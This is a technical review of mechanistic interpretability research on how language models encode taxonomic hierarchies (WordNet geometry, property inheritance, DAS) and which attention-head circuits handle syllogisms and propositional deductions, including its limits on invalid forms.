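$$\ell_{\text{animal}} = (1, 0), \quad \ell_{\text{bird}} = (1, 1), \quad \ell_{\text{fish}} = (1, -1),$$

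and let the word vectors be (1, 1) for "robin", (1, −1) for "trout" and (0, 0) for "oak". "Robin" and "trout" both have a dot product of 1 with the animal vector, and "oak" has 0. With the bird vector, "robin" has 2 and the other two words have 0. The difference between the bird and animal vectors is (0, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 0).

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "robin", "trout" and "oak", which start out equally probable. Adding the animal vector to $\ell$ gives "robin" and "trout" 42 per cent each and "oak" 16 per cent, so birds still have half of the animals' total probability. Adding the bird vector instead gives "robin" about 79 per cent and the others about 11 per cent each, so birds' share of that total rises to 88 per cent.

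The geometry captures both distinctions that subsumption requires. The relation is asymmetric, because $\ell_{\text{bird}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{animal}} - \ell_{\text{bird}})$ is −1, not 0. It is also distinct from association, because if the animal vector is exact, "nest" has a dot product of zero with it, however often "nest" occurs near "bird".

But right angles between each class and its parent do not reproduce Barbara. If the robin vector were (2, 0), its difference from the bird vector (1, 1) would be (1, −1), which is at right angles to the bird vector, as required. But its difference from the animal vector (1, 0) would be (1, 0), which is parallel to the animal vector. Park and colleagues' proof rules out this case only because it starts from nested sets of words, and inclusion between sets is transitive. As with the thermometer alarms, the transitivity comes from the sets rather than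 the vectors.

### Testing the geometry on WordNet

WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning and links specific groups to more general ones. Park and colleagues took its 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes that have at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B. For each class, they used some of the words to find a direction along which members have similar values and differ from the rest of the vocabulary. They then measured other words along that direction, scaled so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else.

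For most noun classes, the members the researchers had held back averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words. Results for Llama 3 8B were largely similar. So the word vectors reflect membership in many classes, including classes of very different sizes.

The right angles were more controversial. Two LessWrong posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and its longer successor, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, report that they appear almost everywhere, even where they should not, as in an example involving sadness and joy, neither of which is a kind of the other.

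A simplified calculation shows how right angles can arise without any hierarchy of meaning. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so we can treat the word vectors as exactly at right angles, each with length 1. If a class is represented by the average of its words' vectors, the vector $\ell_w$ of a parent class with $n$ words has squared length $1/n$. If the child class consists of any $m$ of those words, the dot product of its vector $\ell_z$ with $\ell_w$ is $m \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{n} = 1/n$, so $\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$. This holds whatever the words mean, so "dog", "sandwich" and "running" could form a subclass of a class that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

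That nonsense class comes from a reply to the critics by Park, the paper's first author, who agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines. In Park's new experiments, a class and a randomly chosen parent did not produce right angles, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Shuffled words did produce them, as in the calculation above, as long as the child's words were among the parent's. When Park removed this overlap by splitting the words used to estimate the vectors, only the real words still produced right angles. Park also estimated a vector for joy, which the critics' plot had left out, and found an angle of about 47 degrees between sadness and the difference of the two vectors.

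The split is the best evidence that the right angles reflect meaning. But it concerns only the vectors a model uses to choose its next word, and the paper explicitly excludes the model's internal layers. A model could have this geometry at its output and still answer questions about robins and birds without using it.

### Hierarchy from word counts

The geometry may also have a simpler origin than a need to represent subsumption. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur close together in text. In their small tree of organisms, "bird" is one step from "animal", two from "fish" and four from "tree". They measure roughly the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, and fit the curve

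$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

to its average at each distance $d$. At one, two and four steps the curve gives 0.57, 0.17 and 0.01.

Nava and Wyart prove that when this association is positive and falls with distance, vectors learned from it split the tree's branches from the top down. After a component that reflects only depth, the direction with the most variation separates plants from animals. The next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in Gemma 2B's output vectors and in word2vec, which learns one vector per word from co-occurrence and has no layers in which to apply a rule.

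Much of the geometry can therefore arise just because birds and animals tend to appear in the same passages. Distance in a tree is the same in both directions, so the association between "bird" and "animal" can't by itself determine which class includes the other. The component that varies with depth, however, could mark "animal" as the more general word. This account explains where the geometry comes from but doesn't rule out that a model uses it.

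The same shapes appear outside WordNet. In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), the vectors for three languages of one family form a triangle, and those for four form a tetrahedron. Both shapes are roughly at right angles to the direction for the family. More similar languages also have closer vectors, which family membership alone wouldn't predict, because Dutch and Icelandic are equally Germanic.

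### If birds are daxable, are robins?

To test whether a model uses subsumption, a researcher has to give it an inference that depends on one class including another. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) asked models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is a nonsense word, the model can't have learned beforehand whether robins are daxable. If "birds are daxable" means that all birds are, and isn't a generic like "birds fly", the question is a case of Barbara with the premise "all robins are birds" left out.

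Psychologists call this kind of reasoning property inheritance, and they disagree about how people do it. One view is that people store a hierarchy of categories and pass properties down it. But in 1998 Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. He concluded that people may instead judge how similar the two categories are. They could then reach most of the same conclusions without using a hierarchy.

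To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues needed similar categories where neither includes the other. They began with 2,016 pairs in which one category includes the other, such as toys and dolls. For each broad category, they added an equal number of non-members. Half were the most similar to the category and half the least similar.

One measure of similarity used vectors learned from text, and the other used vectors fitted to human judgements about which of three things is the odd one out. On the second measure, the similarity to birds is 0.95 for eagles, 0.92 for bees, 0.82 for penguins and 0.08 for cabinets. A reasoner that relied on similarity alone would therefore extend a property from birds to bees more readily than to penguins.

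The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They counted an answer as correct if "Yes" was more probable than "No" for a member, or less probable for a non-member. The models answered 79 to 90 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also usually answered "No" when the premise and the question mentioned different properties, so they were not just responding to the pair of nouns.

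The models also gave "Yes" a higher average probability for similar members than for dissimilar ones, as in Sloman's experiments. The same was true of similar and dissimilar non-members, but for these the average seldom exceeded 50 per cent. The exception was Llama 3 8B under the judgement-based measure. A model might thus give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for robins, 0.7 for penguins and 0.4 for bees. Its answers would be correct, but logic would not justify the variation in its confidence.

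### Distributed alignment search

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the place where the models represent that one category is a kind of another. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of activation patching that learns which part of an activation vector to copy. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write down a hypothesis about the steps of the task. Here, the two nouns determine whether "B is a kind of A" is true, and this determines the answer.
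2. They choose a base prompt, such as the question about birds and orchids, and a source prompt, such as the one about birds and robins. "B is a kind of A" is false for the base and true for the source.
3. They run the model on both prompts and record its activation vectors, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$, at the same layer and token position.
4. They rotate both vectors, copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, and rotate the result back. The model finishes the base prompt with the new vector.
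5. They compare the answer with the one the hypothesis predicts. The base prompt now contains the value "true", so the model should answer "Yes".

In symbols, the new vector is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(D R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - D) R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ keeps the copied coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $R$, and the version used here also learns how many coordinates to copy. The copied coordinates span a subspace, a set of directions within the activation space. The researchers then fix the rotation and test it on new prompts. The proportion of answers that match the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy.

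The rotation lets DAS find information that no single neuron carries. Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 0) on the base and (3, 5) on the source, and the model uses only their sum. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the source to the base changes the sum from 2 to 3, and copying only the second changes it to 7. Neither gives the source's sum of 8. A rotation can separate the sum from the difference. Copying only the sum gives (5, 3), which has the source's sum and keeps the base's difference of 2. If DAS succeeds where copying single neurons fails, the model represents the relation in a form that a label on one neuron can't describe.

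Because DAS learns where to intervene, it might produce the desired answers without relying on structure the models already have. To check this, Rodriguez and colleagues trained DAS to make the models prefer the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". Accuracy was always lower than in the real task, which suggests that DAS does depend on existing structure.

The subspace had little effect at the first noun. A model that reads from left to right has not yet processed, at "birds", the word that shows whether the question is about robins or orchids. The effect was much larger at the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. A comparison made on demand would produce this pattern, but so could a stored association, if "robins" activated "bird" and the model then matched "bird" with the earlier noun.

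### Taxonomy or similarity?

The subspace might pass these tests even if it carries similarity, because members of a category tend to resemble it. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore trained DAS on a balanced set of pairs and tested it on the hard ones, in which a member is dissimilar to the category or a non-member is similar to it. The table gives the results for the judgement-based measure, along with each model's ordinary accuracy on the questions. The two DAS columns show the highest interchange accuracy at any location.

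| Model | Correct answers | DAS, balanced pairs | DAS, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Performance was worse on the hard pairs than on the balanced ones, whereas a subspace that tracked only taxonomy would do equally well on both. It was still better than if the subspace had tracked only similarity, which favours the wrong answer in every hard pair and would have led to nearly all of them being wrong. When similarity was measured from text, the drop was smaller, from 86–90 per cent on the balanced pairs to 81–85 per cent on the hard ones.

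In a further experiment, the researchers trained DAS only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so that taxonomy and similarity fitted the training data equally well. Accuracy on the hard pairs then fell substantially in all four models, wherever they intervened. When either property would fit, DAS had relied mostly on similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models' representations.

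The drop in the table could come from the models' own mistakes as well as from the method. Accuracy on the balanced pairs is very close to the models' ordinary accuracy, and similarity explains many of their wrong answers. So DAS may have found the variable that the models use, and that variable may blend class inclusion with similarity. Either way, it can't be read as the premise "all robins are birds", because a premise of that form holds as fully for penguins as for robins.

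Sloman's result makes the models look somewhat human, but his experiments did not ask people to extend properties to similar non-members, for example from birds to bats. People might use categories to decide whether a property carries over and similarity to decide how confident to be. The models' average answers mostly fit that description. If people's answers also did, a similarity effect would be compatible with a stored hierarchy in both people and models.

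### Reversing the question

Reversing the nouns provides another test, because inclusion, unlike similarity, isn't symmetric. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that birds are. Rodriguez and colleagues counted how often a model changed from preferring "Yes" to preferring "No" when they reversed a pair in which one category includes the other. Gemma 2 9B did so 49 per cent of the time, Llama 3 8B 38 per cent, Mistral 7B 37 per cent and Gemma 2 2B only 24 per cent.

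The models may still take account of the direction of the relation despite these low figures. Learning that robins have some hormone is a reason to suspect that other birds have it, so "Yes" can be a sensible guess even though it is not a valid conclusion. The figures also depend on the wording of the prompt, and a different prompt raised the one for Gemma 2 2B from 24 to 55 per cent.

The researchers also reversed pairs on which the DAS intervention had changed "No" to "Yes". When they intervened at the second noun in Gemma 2 9B, the same subspace produced "Yes" in only 7 or 8 per cent of the reversed cases, depending on the similarity measure. In Gemma 2 2B, it did so in 71 or 77 per cent. The subspace therefore seems to be sensitive to direction in the larger model but mostly not in the smaller one. However, the reversed prompts put a broad category where the DAS training prompts had a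 narrow one, and the intervention may have failed for that reason alone.

Intervening on the subspace in Gemma 2 9B at the last token of the prompt produced "Yes" in 39 or 57 per cent of reversed cases. This may be because the model has largely computed its answer by then, so the intervention could copy "Yes" without the relation that led to it.

### Asking about subclasses, domains and ranges

Besides subclass links, an ontology can specify a relation's domain (the class its subjects must belong to) and range (the class its objects must belong to). If the relation "hatched from" has the domain Animal and the range Egg, a reasoner given "Pip hatched from Q" derives that Pip is an animal and Q is an egg.

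Weiqi Wu and colleagues tested language models on all three kinds of knowledge in *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (2023). They asked models such as BERT to fill in missing classes and to draw conclusions implied by this knowledge. The models had memorised some of the knowledge and could use some of it in inferences, but did neither reliably.

Such tests measure only what a model outputs. A model may complete "a robin is a kind of..." with "bird" because it has often seen that sentence. Names such as Pip and Q prevent it from recalling a fact about the individuals, but it could still associate "hatched" with "animal" and "egg". Reversing the relation would help detect this, because a model that assigns the same classes to the same positions after the reversal can't be using the domain and range correctly. Even a perfect score would be compatible with all four forms of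 the relation described above.

### Nested features for animals

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found something that looks like the overlap form. They linked SAE features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations over a prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding features active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a component.

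In an appendix, they apply this to questions about the biological class, order and family of 26 animals. For each species, the component from the question about class was generally contained in the one from the question about order, which was contained in the one from the question about family. More specific categories added features to those of more general ones, as expected if a narrow class is a broad class plus a difference. But each nested set comes from three questions about a single species, such as the angelfish. To represent "all robins are birds" by overlap, the model would need a component for robins that contains the component for birds in general.

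Deng and colleagues also compared the animals with one another by measuring the Jaccard distance between their family components. This distance is the fraction of the two components' combined features that they don't share, so if they share 8 of 12 features, the distance is a third. An algorithm then built a tree of the animals by repeatedly merging the closest groups. Such an algorithm produces a tree from any set of distances, so only the tree's accuracy matters. The tree was very accurate for biological classes but had notable mistakes in orders and families.

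The researchers left these results out of the main paper because Gemma 2 2B could not answer the questions reliably and changing the components did not steer its answers well. The model answered questions about countries perfectly, and replacing one country's component with another's produced the intended answer 96 per cent of the time. There is no comparable causal evidence for the animal components, and a tree built from shared features could reflect the same mixture of taxonomy and similarity that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

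## Circuits found for syllogisms and other deductions

When a prompt states both premises of a syllogism, a model doesn't need to have stored a fact such as "robins are birds", but it still has to connect the premises. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium does this for Barbara with a circuit of attention heads that pick out the repeated term and lower its logit.

### The prompts and the measure

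Each prompt reads "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where A, B and C stand for three letters drawn at random from the alphabet. An answer counts as correct if the model gives C a higher logit than B, even if it ranks another token, such as "the", above both. A model that guessed between the two letters would be right half the time.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. Kim and colleagues chose it because accuracy rose sharply from the smallest GPT-2 model to this one, but it prefers C on only 67 per cent of Barbara prompts.

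To find the attention heads that matter, the researchers corrupted the prompts in two ways and restored activations from the intact version. One corruption replaces the second B with an unused letter and shows which heads help connect the premises.

The other corruption replaces every term, so the prompt might become "All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all D are". The researchers still measure the logits of B and C, which no longer appear in the prompt. If restoring a head's activation raises C's logit relative to B's, the head carries information for C or against B. If it lowers C's logit relative to B's, the head carries information for B. This test finds the heads that bring terms to the end of the prompt.

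### From "all A are" to C

The conclusion begins with "all A are", the same words that come just before B in the first premise. Several attention heads respond to this repetition, including head 9 in layer 9 (9.9) and head 1 in layer 12 (12.1). At the last token of the prompt, they attend strongly to the first B and raise its logit. If nothing else happened, the model would repeat the first premise.

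At the second B, four heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that the letter has occurred before. They are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here that is the token just after the first B, which probably holds information about B by this point, because other heads copy each token's identity one position forward.

Head 11.10 then acts at the position of C. It gives the second B an average attention weight of 0.15, more than any other position, and adds a vector to the residual stream at C that lowers the logit of B. Kim and colleagues inferred this effect from the head's weights by calculating how attention to each letter of the alphabet would change the logit of every letter. Attention to a letter strongly lowered that letter's own logit. The calculation is approximate because it leaves out the rescaling steps inside the model.

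Three later heads, 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12, attend from the last token to C and copy information from there, presumably including both the letter C and the signal against B. Head 19.1 attends to the second B and to A, and also works against B. The information at the last token begins to favour C at about layer 14.

The model thus starts to repeat the first premise and then suppresses the repetition. No step compares two classes or requires information about what the letters stand for. Similar suppression also occurs outside logic. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examined prompts that contain a false statement, where a model can either repeat the false word or recall the true one. Two heads that strongly supported the true answer attended mainly to the false word, so they too suppressed the token they attended to.

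### Removing the heads

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by mean ablation. The preference for C declined as they ablated the circuit's heads one after another, from the late layers to the early ones. When they kept these heads and ablated all the others, the preference returned to its original level. Both results held when they used numbers instead of letters, and when they changed "All A are B" to "Each A is B".

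They conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient. They use "necessary" to mean only that performance falls without the circuit, not that the model can't do the task at all. The circuit is sufficient only relative to other attention heads, because the MLP blocks kept working in every test. The results show which heads matter for handling the terms, but not whether any neurons help those heads.

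### Replacing the letters with words

A circuit found on arguments that use letters as terms might not operate when the terms are familiar words. Kim and colleagues therefore built two more sets of Barbara arguments from a database of general knowledge. One had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." The other had at least one false premise, as in the argument about blond pilots.

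Removing the circuit's heads lowered performance on both sets. Keeping only those heads largely restored it when the premises were true, but not when they were false. Kim and colleagues suggest that other heads encode beliefs and interfere with the reasoning.

That explanation doesn't fit the second result very well. In the pilot argument, a head that encoded common beliefs would favour "people" over "blond", because the first premise is true and the conclusion is false. Removing such heads should therefore have made the valid answer, "blond", more likely. Since performance stayed below the full model's, the removed heads seem on balance to have favoured the valid answer. They might have counteracted associations stored in the MLP blocks, but nobody tested this.

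The researchers found clearer evidence of a content effect by changing only the subject term. For example, replacing both mentions of "robins" with "chairs" in "All robins are birds. All birds are animals. Therefore, all robins are" would make the first premise false, but "animals" would still be the valid completion. When the terms were letters, the change made no difference on average (0.00). When they were words, it reduced the logit difference by 0.66, about three times its original size, so the average must have gone from about 0.22 in favour of the valid conclusion to about 0.44 in favour of the middle term.

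The size of the effect varied widely between arguments, but on average the model depended on a word that shouldn't have mattered. It may have used a stored association between the subject and the predicate, such as "men" and "mortal", or a false first premise could have affected it in some other way. The test shows that content matters, but doesn't locate a concept of a robin or a man.

### Fifteen valid forms

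Kim and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium on all 15 syllogism forms that are valid even if some of the classes are empty. Each prompt left out the last term of the conclusion. The table groups their results by figure. In the second column, "A–B" means that A is the subject and B the predicate, and the premises are in the order the model read them.

| Figure | Premises | Accuracy by form | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
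| 1 | A–B, B–C | Barbara 67%, Celarent 59%, Darii 43%, Ferio 18% | 47% |
| 2 | A–B, C–B | Baroco 24%, Festino 9%, Cesare 8%, Camestres 4% | 11% |
| 3 | B–A, B–C | Datisi 84%, Disamis 68%, Ferison 53%, Bocardo 22% | 57% |
| 4 | B–A, C–B | Dimaris 68%, Fresison 53%, Camenes 24% | 48% |

The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model was at least 60 per cent accurate (Datisi, Disamis, Dimaris and Barbara). Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit's components are important for syllogisms in general. But the model did worse than guessing on eight of the 15 forms. On Camestres ("No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are"), it preferred the middle term, B, in 96 per cent of prompts.

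The syllogisms Darii and Datisi differ only in their first premise. Darii is "Some A are B. All B are C. Therefore, some A are C." Datisi starts with "Some B are A", which is true in the same circumstances as "Some A are B". A reasoner that used the meaning of the premises would find the two equally easy, apart from having to turn one sentence round, but GPT-2 Medium got 43 per cent of the Darii prompts right and 84 per cent of the Datisi prompts.

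The circuit suggests why. In figures 1 and 2, the conclusion repeats the words "A are" from the first premise, where B came next, so the early heads pull towards B. In figures 3 and 4, B doesn't follow A in this way. Suppression at the position of C also depends on word order. Because the model reads from left to right, it can detect there that B is repeated only if both mentions of B come before C, as they do in figures 1 and 3. Figure 2, which has the pull towards B but no suppression, has by far the lowest average, while figure 3, which has only the suppression, has the highest.

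This explanation is an inference from the table, and Kim and colleagues do not report it. It also leaves out the quantifiers, which clearly affect the model, since accuracy in figure 1 ranges from 18 to 67 per cent although the terms are always in the same order. But in all 15 tests the prompt supplies the conclusion's quantifier, so the model does not have to work it out.

### Other models

Kim and colleagues repeated the patching analysis on other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large and XL showed similar suppression, but larger models seemed to involve more heads. A GPT-2 Medium model further trained on argumentative texts had almost the same activation patterns as the original, which suggests that the circuit develops when the model first learns to predict text.

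Llama 3.2 1B and two of the Pythia models also had a compatible circuit. One of these, Pythia 1B, preferred C on only 30 per cent of the letter prompts, so a model can have the suppression pattern and still usually give the wrong answer. Llama 3.2 1B was right on all the letter prompts, 81 per cent of the arguments with true premises and 70 per cent of those with false ones.

Two Qwen 2.5 models did better, scoring 100 per cent on letters and 90 per cent on false premises. They suppress the middle term, B, at the last token of the prompt instead of at C. By then the model has read both mentions of B, whatever their order, so this version of the mechanism could also work in figure 2.

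### An invalid argument that suppression would accept

Suppose a model followed the rule "never complete the conclusion with the term that occurs in both premises". It would be right on every prompt in all 15 forms, because the measure offers only B and C, and B is always the repeated term. The rule doesn't mention quantifiers or the positions of the terms, so it would treat many invalid arguments in the same way. For example:

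> All A are B.
> All C are B.
> Therefore, all A are...

B is again the repeated term, so the rule favours C. If A is robins, B is animals and C is trout, the model would complete the sentence as "all robins are trout". Completing it with B would at least give "all robins are animals", which is true and follows from the first premise.

Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of the undistributed middle. A sentence distributes a term if it makes a claim about every member of the class. "All robins are animals" makes a claim about every robin but not about every animal. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a program for judging syllogisms, explains that an argument is valid only if at least one premise distributes the middle term. The middle term here is "animals," and neither premise makes a claim about all animals.

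GPT-2 Medium would probably not make this mistake, because the terms are in the same order as in figure 2, where it preferred B to C in 76 to 96 per cent of prompts. By preferring B, it would seem to have recognised that the argument is invalid, but it also prefers B when the argument is valid. The Qwen models are more likely to make the mistake because they suppress the middle term at the end of the prompt.

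A better test for GPT-2 Medium would keep Barbara's word order but change one quantifier, giving "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are". If A, B and C are robins, birds and penguins, suppressing B would lead to "all robins are penguins". The prompt still has the repeated words "A are" and two mentions of B before C, which are all that the circuit is known to use. Only a component that responded to "some" could prevent the mistake. Changing "All A are B" to "Each A is B" doesn't test for such a component, because both sentences mean the same thing.

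The suppression can't depend on the conclusion's quantifier either. The premises "All birds are animals. Some birds are penguins" imply that some animals are penguins, but not that all animals are. Head 11.10 acts at "penguins", before the model processes any of the conclusion, so its contribution must be the same for both conclusions, and later heads would have to distinguish the valid one from the invalid one.

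Kim and colleagues tested their circuit only on valid forms, and there seems to be no published test of it on invalid ones. Studies of models' answers show that this omission matters. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models on 64 pairs of premises. "Nothing follows" is the right answer for 37 of them, but the models rarely gave it.

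Testing only valid arguments also makes simple rules of thumb look better than they are. One such rule, the atmosphere heuristic, copies the kind of quantifier in the premises, so two premises with "all" lead to a conclusion with "all". In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) calculated that it predicts 62.5 per cent of the correct conclusions for valid syllogisms and none of the correct answers for invalid ones. In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B drew a conclusion even though the prompt contained arguments of the same form with the answer "nothing follows".

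Training on logic doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lists an argument that three models misjudged after such training: at least one spoon is a kitchen tool, and some utensils are spoons, so some utensils are kitchen tools. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the spoons that are kitchen tools might not be utensils. The models may have accepted the argument because its conclusion is believable, so this example can't show that they suppressed a repeated term.

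Kim and colleagues limited their analysis of the circuit to particular templates and mostly to the transitive step, and they say that more complex reasoning might involve other processes. They conclude that the models learn mechanisms that transfer between arguments but do not involve general, abstract logical primitives, which are basic operations that a reasoner could combine to follow any rule of inference.

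### Finding the right rule and the right facts

Propositional logic deals with whole statements and words such as "or" and "implies" instead of classes and quantifiers. Its arguments can require a model to choose among several premises, which Barbara doesn't. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied problems like this one:

> A or B implies C. D implies E.
> A is true. B is false. D is true.
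> What is the truth value of C?

The model must write a short proof before answering. Here the proof starts with "A is true", so the model must find the rule about C and then the fact that satisfies it before it can write even the first word. Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E, whose proof starts with D, and patched activations between the two versions. They examined Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models, which solved 70 to 86 per cent of the problems.

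In Gemma 2 9B, they found four groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. Rule-locating heads find the rule that the question is about. At the queried letter, one of them gives over 85 per cent of its attention to the same letter in that rule.
2. Rule-moving heads carry this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the sentence that states the relevant fact.
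4. Decision heads attend to the letter that begins the proof.

Hong and colleagues then let only 13 heads from these groups work normally and gave all the others the activations they have when the question is about E. The model kept 94 per cent of its original preference for the right first letter. When none of the heads worked normally, it preferred the letter for the other question just as strongly. Leaving out only the rule-locating heads gave almost the same result, while leaving out the fact-processing heads reduced the preference to 17 per cent.

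Most of this circuit acts only after the model has read the question, so, unlike the suppression at C in GPT-2 Medium, it can depend on what the question asks. The larger model, Gemma 2 27B, also has heads that attend to "and" and "or" in the rules. Patching these heads between prompts that differ only in which of the two words they use strongly affects the answer. This is direct evidence that some components respond to a logical word. Kim and colleagues found nothing similar for "all" and "some".

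*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) later covered more rules of inference, testing 11 propositional rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen3 models. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and ends with "C is". Some prompts require an additional step.

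They replaced activations at the facts, the logical expression or the question with averages, one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it doesn't simply reflect the order of the text. Information also gathered at the last token of each part. On harder problems, the words "true" and "false" in the stated facts still influenced the answer in late layers, so the model may have had to use them again.

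Chen and colleagues also sorted attention heads into three roles. Some mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, some move information within a part, and some retrieve the truth values. In Qwen3 14B, ablating 64 retrieval heads reduced the gap in probability between the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads without any of these roles slightly increased it. The distinction was much less clear in the other model families. In Mistral, ablating random heads was also very harmful, and in Llama, ablating eight heads of any role did about as much damage as ablating 64. The analysis can't explain the models' mistakes because it includes only pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version. For Llama and Mistral, that was 35 to 40 per cent of the pairs.

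### Choosing the next step of a proof

Current models often write out many steps before they answer. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the heads that control these steps. The models received a list of facts, represented by letters, and rules. They wrote each step in a fixed notation: the known facts, the facts selected, the rule applied and the new fact derived.

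The models' predictions were confident for most of the notation and uncertain mainly about which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. For each of these decisions, the researchers changed the facts or rules it depended on, then patched attention heads to see which ones restored the original choice. One head in Llama 3.1 8B had an especially large effect on the choice of rule, restoring more than 30 percentage points of the original probability.

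Setting about 3 per cent of the heads to zero reduced the accuracy of the reasoning steps almost to nothing, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm. The heads also mattered on two established reasoning tests. Without them, Phi-4 scored 44.6 per cent on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2 per cent on ProofWriter, which has three. It still wrote proofs in the right format, but its answers were probably guesses.

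These heads aren't used only for deduction. Removing all of them lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, considerably more than removing random heads did. Several heads also had more than one role in the proofs. For example, head 11.12 in Llama 3.1 8B read facts, rules and the conditions of rules. Attention heads can therefore be as hard to label as polysemantic neurons.

### What about the MLP neurons?

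None of these studies tested individual MLP neurons. Kim et al. and Nguyen et al. ablated only attention heads. Hong et al. patched whole MLP blocks, and most scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means a strong effect. The first block scored higher, but Hong et al. regard it as part of how the model encodes each token.

The neurons may still contribute despite these low scores. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the letter that the question asked about, so patching could detect only activity that depended on this letter. A neuron that helped process "or" in the same way for both prompts would have had the same activation in each, so copying it would have changed nothing.

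By contrast, Chen and colleagues replaced MLP activations with averages and found that the MLP blocks did affect the answer, in the same order as the attention heads (facts, then expression, then question). They say this shows when the MLP blocks matter but not what the blocks compute. The blocks might encode the truth values, carry out operations such as "or", or combine the results.

Nguyen and colleagues left out the MLP blocks because earlier work suggests that attention heads move information while MLP blocks store facts. This is reasonable when the facts are arbitrary letters. But if the earlier work is right, their analysis leaves out the part of the model most likely to contain concepts of robins, birds and animals. Researchers have found circuits of individual neurons for other tasks, such as the one about Dallas, so methods for testing neurons in a syllogism already exist.

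### Deduction without any MLP neurons

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, show that a transformer can carry out a chain of inferences with no MLP neurons at all. They trained small models from scratch on problems with five rules, such as:

> C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E

The task is to determine whether A>F follows, where ">" means "implies". The model first writes the chain A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F and then 1 for yes. If the chain breaks, it writes 0. A model with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLP blocks learned to do this almost perfectly from 3,072 examples, and it did equally well on new problems. Only about a fifth of the training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, but one success is enough to show that the architecture can do the task.

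Once the model has written "A>", its first layer copies A onto the position of the ">". The same layer has also copied the first letter of each rule onto the position of the rule's second letter, so the B in "A>B" now carries the label A. The head in the second layer attends to this B because of its label, and writes it. After the next comma, the head attends to the rule that begins with B, which is "B>C". On average, it gives more than 99 per cent of its attention to the right position in both steps. At the end, the model checks whether F occurs as the second letter of any rule in the chain.

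This is closer to transitive inference than suppressing a repeated term is. Given A>B and C>B, the model would search for a rule that begins with B and find none, so it should not conclude A>C. This prediction follows from the mechanism Maltoni and Ferrara describe, though they don't report a separate test of this case. The model has also learned only one kind of rule, so it has no equivalent of "some" to confuse with "all". They also point out that even if a small model can solve a problem this way, large language models may not.

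The small model can also write down its intermediate steps, whereas a model that completes a syllogism has to compute the answer before it writes its first word. In a second task, Maltoni and Ferrara had models write the path from the root of a branching tree to a given leaf. The model has to work out the whole path before it can choose the first branch. A six-layer model learned to trace the path backwards from the leaf, roughly one link per layer, and solved 99.9 per cent of the problems. The two-layer model without MLP blocks solved only 54 per cent, but 99.7 per cent when it could write the path in reverse, starting at the leaf.

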